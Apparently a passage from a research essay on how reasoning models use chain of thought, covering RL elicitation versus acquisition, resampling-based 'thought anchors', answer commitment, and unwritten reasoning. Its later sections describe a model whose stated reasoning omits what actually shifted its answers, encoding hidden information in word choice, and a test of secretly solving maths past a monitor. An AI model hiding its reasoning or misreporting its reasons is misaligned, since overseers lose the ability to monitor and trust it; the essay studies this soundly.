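Premise 1 is true of each training step. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem with no correct attempt provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. But the model changes between steps. Suppose a hard problem needs three unusual moves, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If the training set also contains easier problems that need only one of the moves,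 RL might raise each move's success rate to 90%. The model would then solve the hard problem about 73% of the time, even though RL never reinforced a correct answer to it.

Familiar maths tasks provide good evidence for premise 2, but the string and rewriting tasks are counterexamples. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up only on tasks they already do fairly well.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because a model can get the right answer without reasoning correctly. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing has a pass@1024 of 64%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of a base model's reasoning ability. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would remove most lucky guesses, but the result would still depend on how many attempts the researcher allows.

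The experiments on features, weights and steering give some support to Premise 4. But the premise doesn't rule out acquisition, because a new combination of old skills also reuses existing parts.

### A rare skill made reliable

Suppose RL raises a base model's pass rate on a kind of problem from 0.1% to 90%. The same increase can occur in two very different cases.

In one case, the base model can carry out a reliable method but almost never uses it. RL then only has to make the model use that method more often, which is elicitation. In the other case, the base model always uses the right method but makes mistakes in carrying it out. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 87% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.8% raises the success rate on the whole problem to about 90%. The base model never had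 a reliable version of this skill, so I would count this as acquisition, even if RL only adjusted existing circuits.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving the base model the opening lines of a correct solution and letting it continue. Its success rate should rise to nearly 90% if its only problem is choosing the method, but should hardly change if it fails at the individual steps.

Swapping weights would test whether RL changed only the model's choice of method or improved how it carries out the steps. Researchers could identify the components that carry out the steps in the RL-trained model and replace their weights with those from the base model. Performance should barely fall if RL changed only the choice of method, but most of the gain should disappear if RL improved the steps. Researchers could also ablate these components during the base model's rare successes. If the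 successes continued at the same rate, the base model was probably reaching the answer in another way, perhaps by guessing.

Tests of skill composition also require knowing what the base model saw in pretraining, because a combination that looks new may be a rare one from the training data. Researchers have this information for the artificial tasks, but rarely for large models trained on web text. A useful next step would be to pretrain a larger model on fully recorded data, train it with RL for thousands of steps, and run these tests on problems whose reasoning a program can check.

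## Written reasoning as a stage of processing

Models trained to reason write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied solutions, averaging about 4,200 tokens, to hard maths problems. The network runs once for every token, so an account of one run explains how the model chose one token but not why it switched from one method to another. To explain the switch, researchers also have to treat the written steps as stages of processing and study how each one affects later steps.

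### Two routes from one word to the next

A written token carries only a few bits of information to later positions, but every layer there can use them. The stored keys and values hold far more information, but they pass a result only to layers above the one that computed it.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a calculation needs 100 steps, each of which takes one layer and uses the result of the previous step. The model can't finish this through stored keys and values alone, however many tokens it produces, because each step has to happen in a higher layer than the last. It has to write down at least one intermediate result so that the next step can start from layer 1. If the 100 steps were independent lookups, the model could spread them over many positions without writing down any of the results.

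### What a written step can do

Suppose a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and writes "Twice 21 is 42" before it answers 49. This step could have three roles:

- It carries a result if the model needs to read 42 from it to get the answer.
- It gives the model more computation if the model needs the extra token positions, whatever words fill them.
- It reports work done elsewhere if the model would reach the same answer without it.

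Changing the step and letting the model continue can separate these roles.

| Change to the step | If it carries a result | If it gives more computation | If it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 42 to 44 | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| Replace it with filler of the same length | Often wrong | 49 | 49 |
| Delete it | Often wrong | Often wrong | 49 |

One step can have several roles, and real results are rarely this clear. The model may detect that twice 21 isn't 44 and correct the error, just as backup heads compensate for an ablated head. The answer then stays at 49 even though the model would normally have relied on the step.

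Editing a finished solution causes another problem. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a completed chain mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer, such as "the answer is 49", rather than the working above it. If so, editing 42 would not change the model's answer, even if the model had needed 42 when it first wrote the solution. It is therefore better to cut the text off after the edit. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly screens out steps that give the answer away, such as those containing the final boxed expression, when it tests whether selected steps are sufficient for the answer.

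### Resampling and thought anchors

An edited or deleted sentence also leaves the model with a text it would probably never have written. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by letting the model write the alternatives. They go back to the point just before a sentence S, have the model finish the solution 100 times from there, and do the same from just after S. They then discard the runs in which the model replaced S with a sentence of similar meaning, and compare the final answers:

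importance(S) = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S)

For example, suppose the answer is 19 in 40% of runs without S and in 90% of runs with S, and is 20 in all the others. The importance of S is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75 nats.

The team applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. They chose ten problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong solution to each. Sentences containing plans, doubts or backtracking were more important on average than those containing calculations or recalled facts. The researchers call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

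An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It gave a different ranking, in which calculations changed the answers most.

The methods disagree, for example, when the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first led toward 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Sentence 13 of the reasoning switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share of runs that ended in the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point doesn't reveal this sentence's effect, because the model has chosen the method but not yet done the arithmetic.

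Resampling has the opposite problem, because it can underrate a step that the solution needs. Once the model has written that it will convert 66666 to decimal, it will almost certainly calculate 419,430, either in the resampled sentence or in a later one, so the calculation gets a low score. I would read the scores as showing which sentences set the model's approach, not how much each sentence contributes to the solution.

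Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, mostly in the later layers, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations. Ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. In another test, the team kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. In the base-16 problem, blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck "20 bits", changed the predictions for sentence 66, where it explained that leading zeros don't count.

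Both measures agreed only weakly with resampling, with average rank correlations of 0.22 for the heads and 0.20 for blocked attention. Some disagreement is expected because resampling, unlike blocking attention, includes effects that pass through other sentences. How strongly the heads attend to a sentence also depends partly on its position in the solution. The finding about plans and backtracking is therefore better supported than any claim about a single sentence, though it comes mainly from 20 solutions by one model.

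### When the answer settles

Bogdan and colleagues left out everything the model wrote after its answer had stopped changing, which can be a large part of the text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the preferred answers of several families of reasoning models after every step. The models typically moved from passing guesses to one stable answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability.

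These late steps seem to report an answer the model has already reached. The measurement is similar to the forced answers that missed sentence 13, but Scalena and colleagues also tested the claim directly. They trained probes to detect the boundary from the model's activations and stopped the reasoning there, which shortened it by up to 55% and hardly affected performance. Checking an answer may still be worthwhile on the few problems where the first stable answer is wrong.

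In shorter chains, the steps stay useful for longer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that they stop helping at step 5 of 6 in school maths, steps 9 to 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and steps 11 to 16 of 16 in a logic task. After that point, the activations mostly still tracked the task's structure, but this information no longer affected the answer. In a Gemma model on the logic task, further steps interfered with an answer the model had already computed.

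A sentence that seems only to state the answer can still determine it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important a judge considers each step with how much that step changes the outcome. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, several kinds of step influenced the outcome, and statements of the final answer had the most influence. Reading a solution is therefore an unreliable way to tell which sentences only report the answer.

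### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Current models can do much more without written reasoning than models from a year ago. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The finding should also apply to the widely available Claude Fable 5.2, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than the written reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey lists both findings among the reasons for Anthropic's work on monitoring activations directly.

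OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured models' time horizons on competition maths with no written reasoning. A model's time horizon is the time people need for problems that the model solves half the time. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

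A separate test used 37 benchmarks on many subjects. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is fragile. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to fit a curve. The testers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. The raw scores need no such assumption:

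| Task, with an immediate answer | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 pattern puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Transformers can combine hops in parallel, as Sanford and colleagues proved for chains within a prompt, so Astra's perfect score on lookups doesn't mean that it takes ten steps in sequence. Sudoku and KenKen may be harder to split into parallel steps.

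The same testers found direct evidence that extra positions can help even when they contain no information about the problem. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12.4 points, so the gain must come from the additional computation. But just ten counting tokens lowered the score on a numerical strategy test by 14 points.

According to OpenAI, when Astra is free to reason, its chains of thought are also shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty, which explains most of the drop in how much they reveal. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then named the right official. Recalling one name probably needs no written steps, so this example shows only that the text can be unrelated to the answer.

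Raschka discusses rumours that Astra uses looped layers and asks whether they are related to hidden reasoning. Looping would let a model take more sequential steps before producing each token. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain why Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models. This ability has grown along with its performance without written reasoning.

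### Important steps that describe the wrong computation

A written reasoning step can affect the final answer even if it misdescribes how the model computed its result. For example, a model that adds 36 and 59 by the two parallel paths found in Claude 3.5 Haiku might write "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1". Later steps could depend on that sentence even though the model didn't carry a 1 when it computed the sum.

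In a more worrying case, OpenAI tested Astra on health questions and found that a controlled change to the input shifted its answers, while its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Longer reasoning didn't fix this. Resampling wouldn't reveal the omission, because the stated reasons might well influence the answer too and so score as important. To detect it, researchers have to change the suspected influence and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

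The usual reply is that hard tasks force a model to put some of its real work into text:

1. One run of the network can perform only a limited number of steps that build on one another.
2. Some tasks need more steps than that.
3. Only written tokens can take a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones.
4. On those tasks, the model must therefore write down intermediate results.

Premises 1 and 3 follow from the design of a standard transformer. Premise 2 is true of fewer tasks than it seems, because networks can often do a long sequence of steps in parallel. If the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their shuffling task held beyond the depths they tested, 48 layers would be enough to track about 10,000 shuffles. When a model does have to write something down, one intermediate result may be enough for dozens of further steps.

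The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Five cups can be in 120 different orders, so a model could encode their order in its choice of a single ordinary word. OpenAI tested for hidden reasoning by asking Astra to secretly solve maths problems while it worked on programming tasks. The maths problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the maths every time. This is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long calculations in unrelated text, although the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths.

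A commenter on the time-horizon estimate worries that Astra could repeatedly do many minutes' worth of unwritten planning during a long task. The serial argument limits this somewhat, because later positions can read an unwritten plan from the stored keys and values only in layers above those that produced it, so such plans can't build on one another indefinitely. However, a model can let a hint sway its answer within a single run, since this takes few steps.
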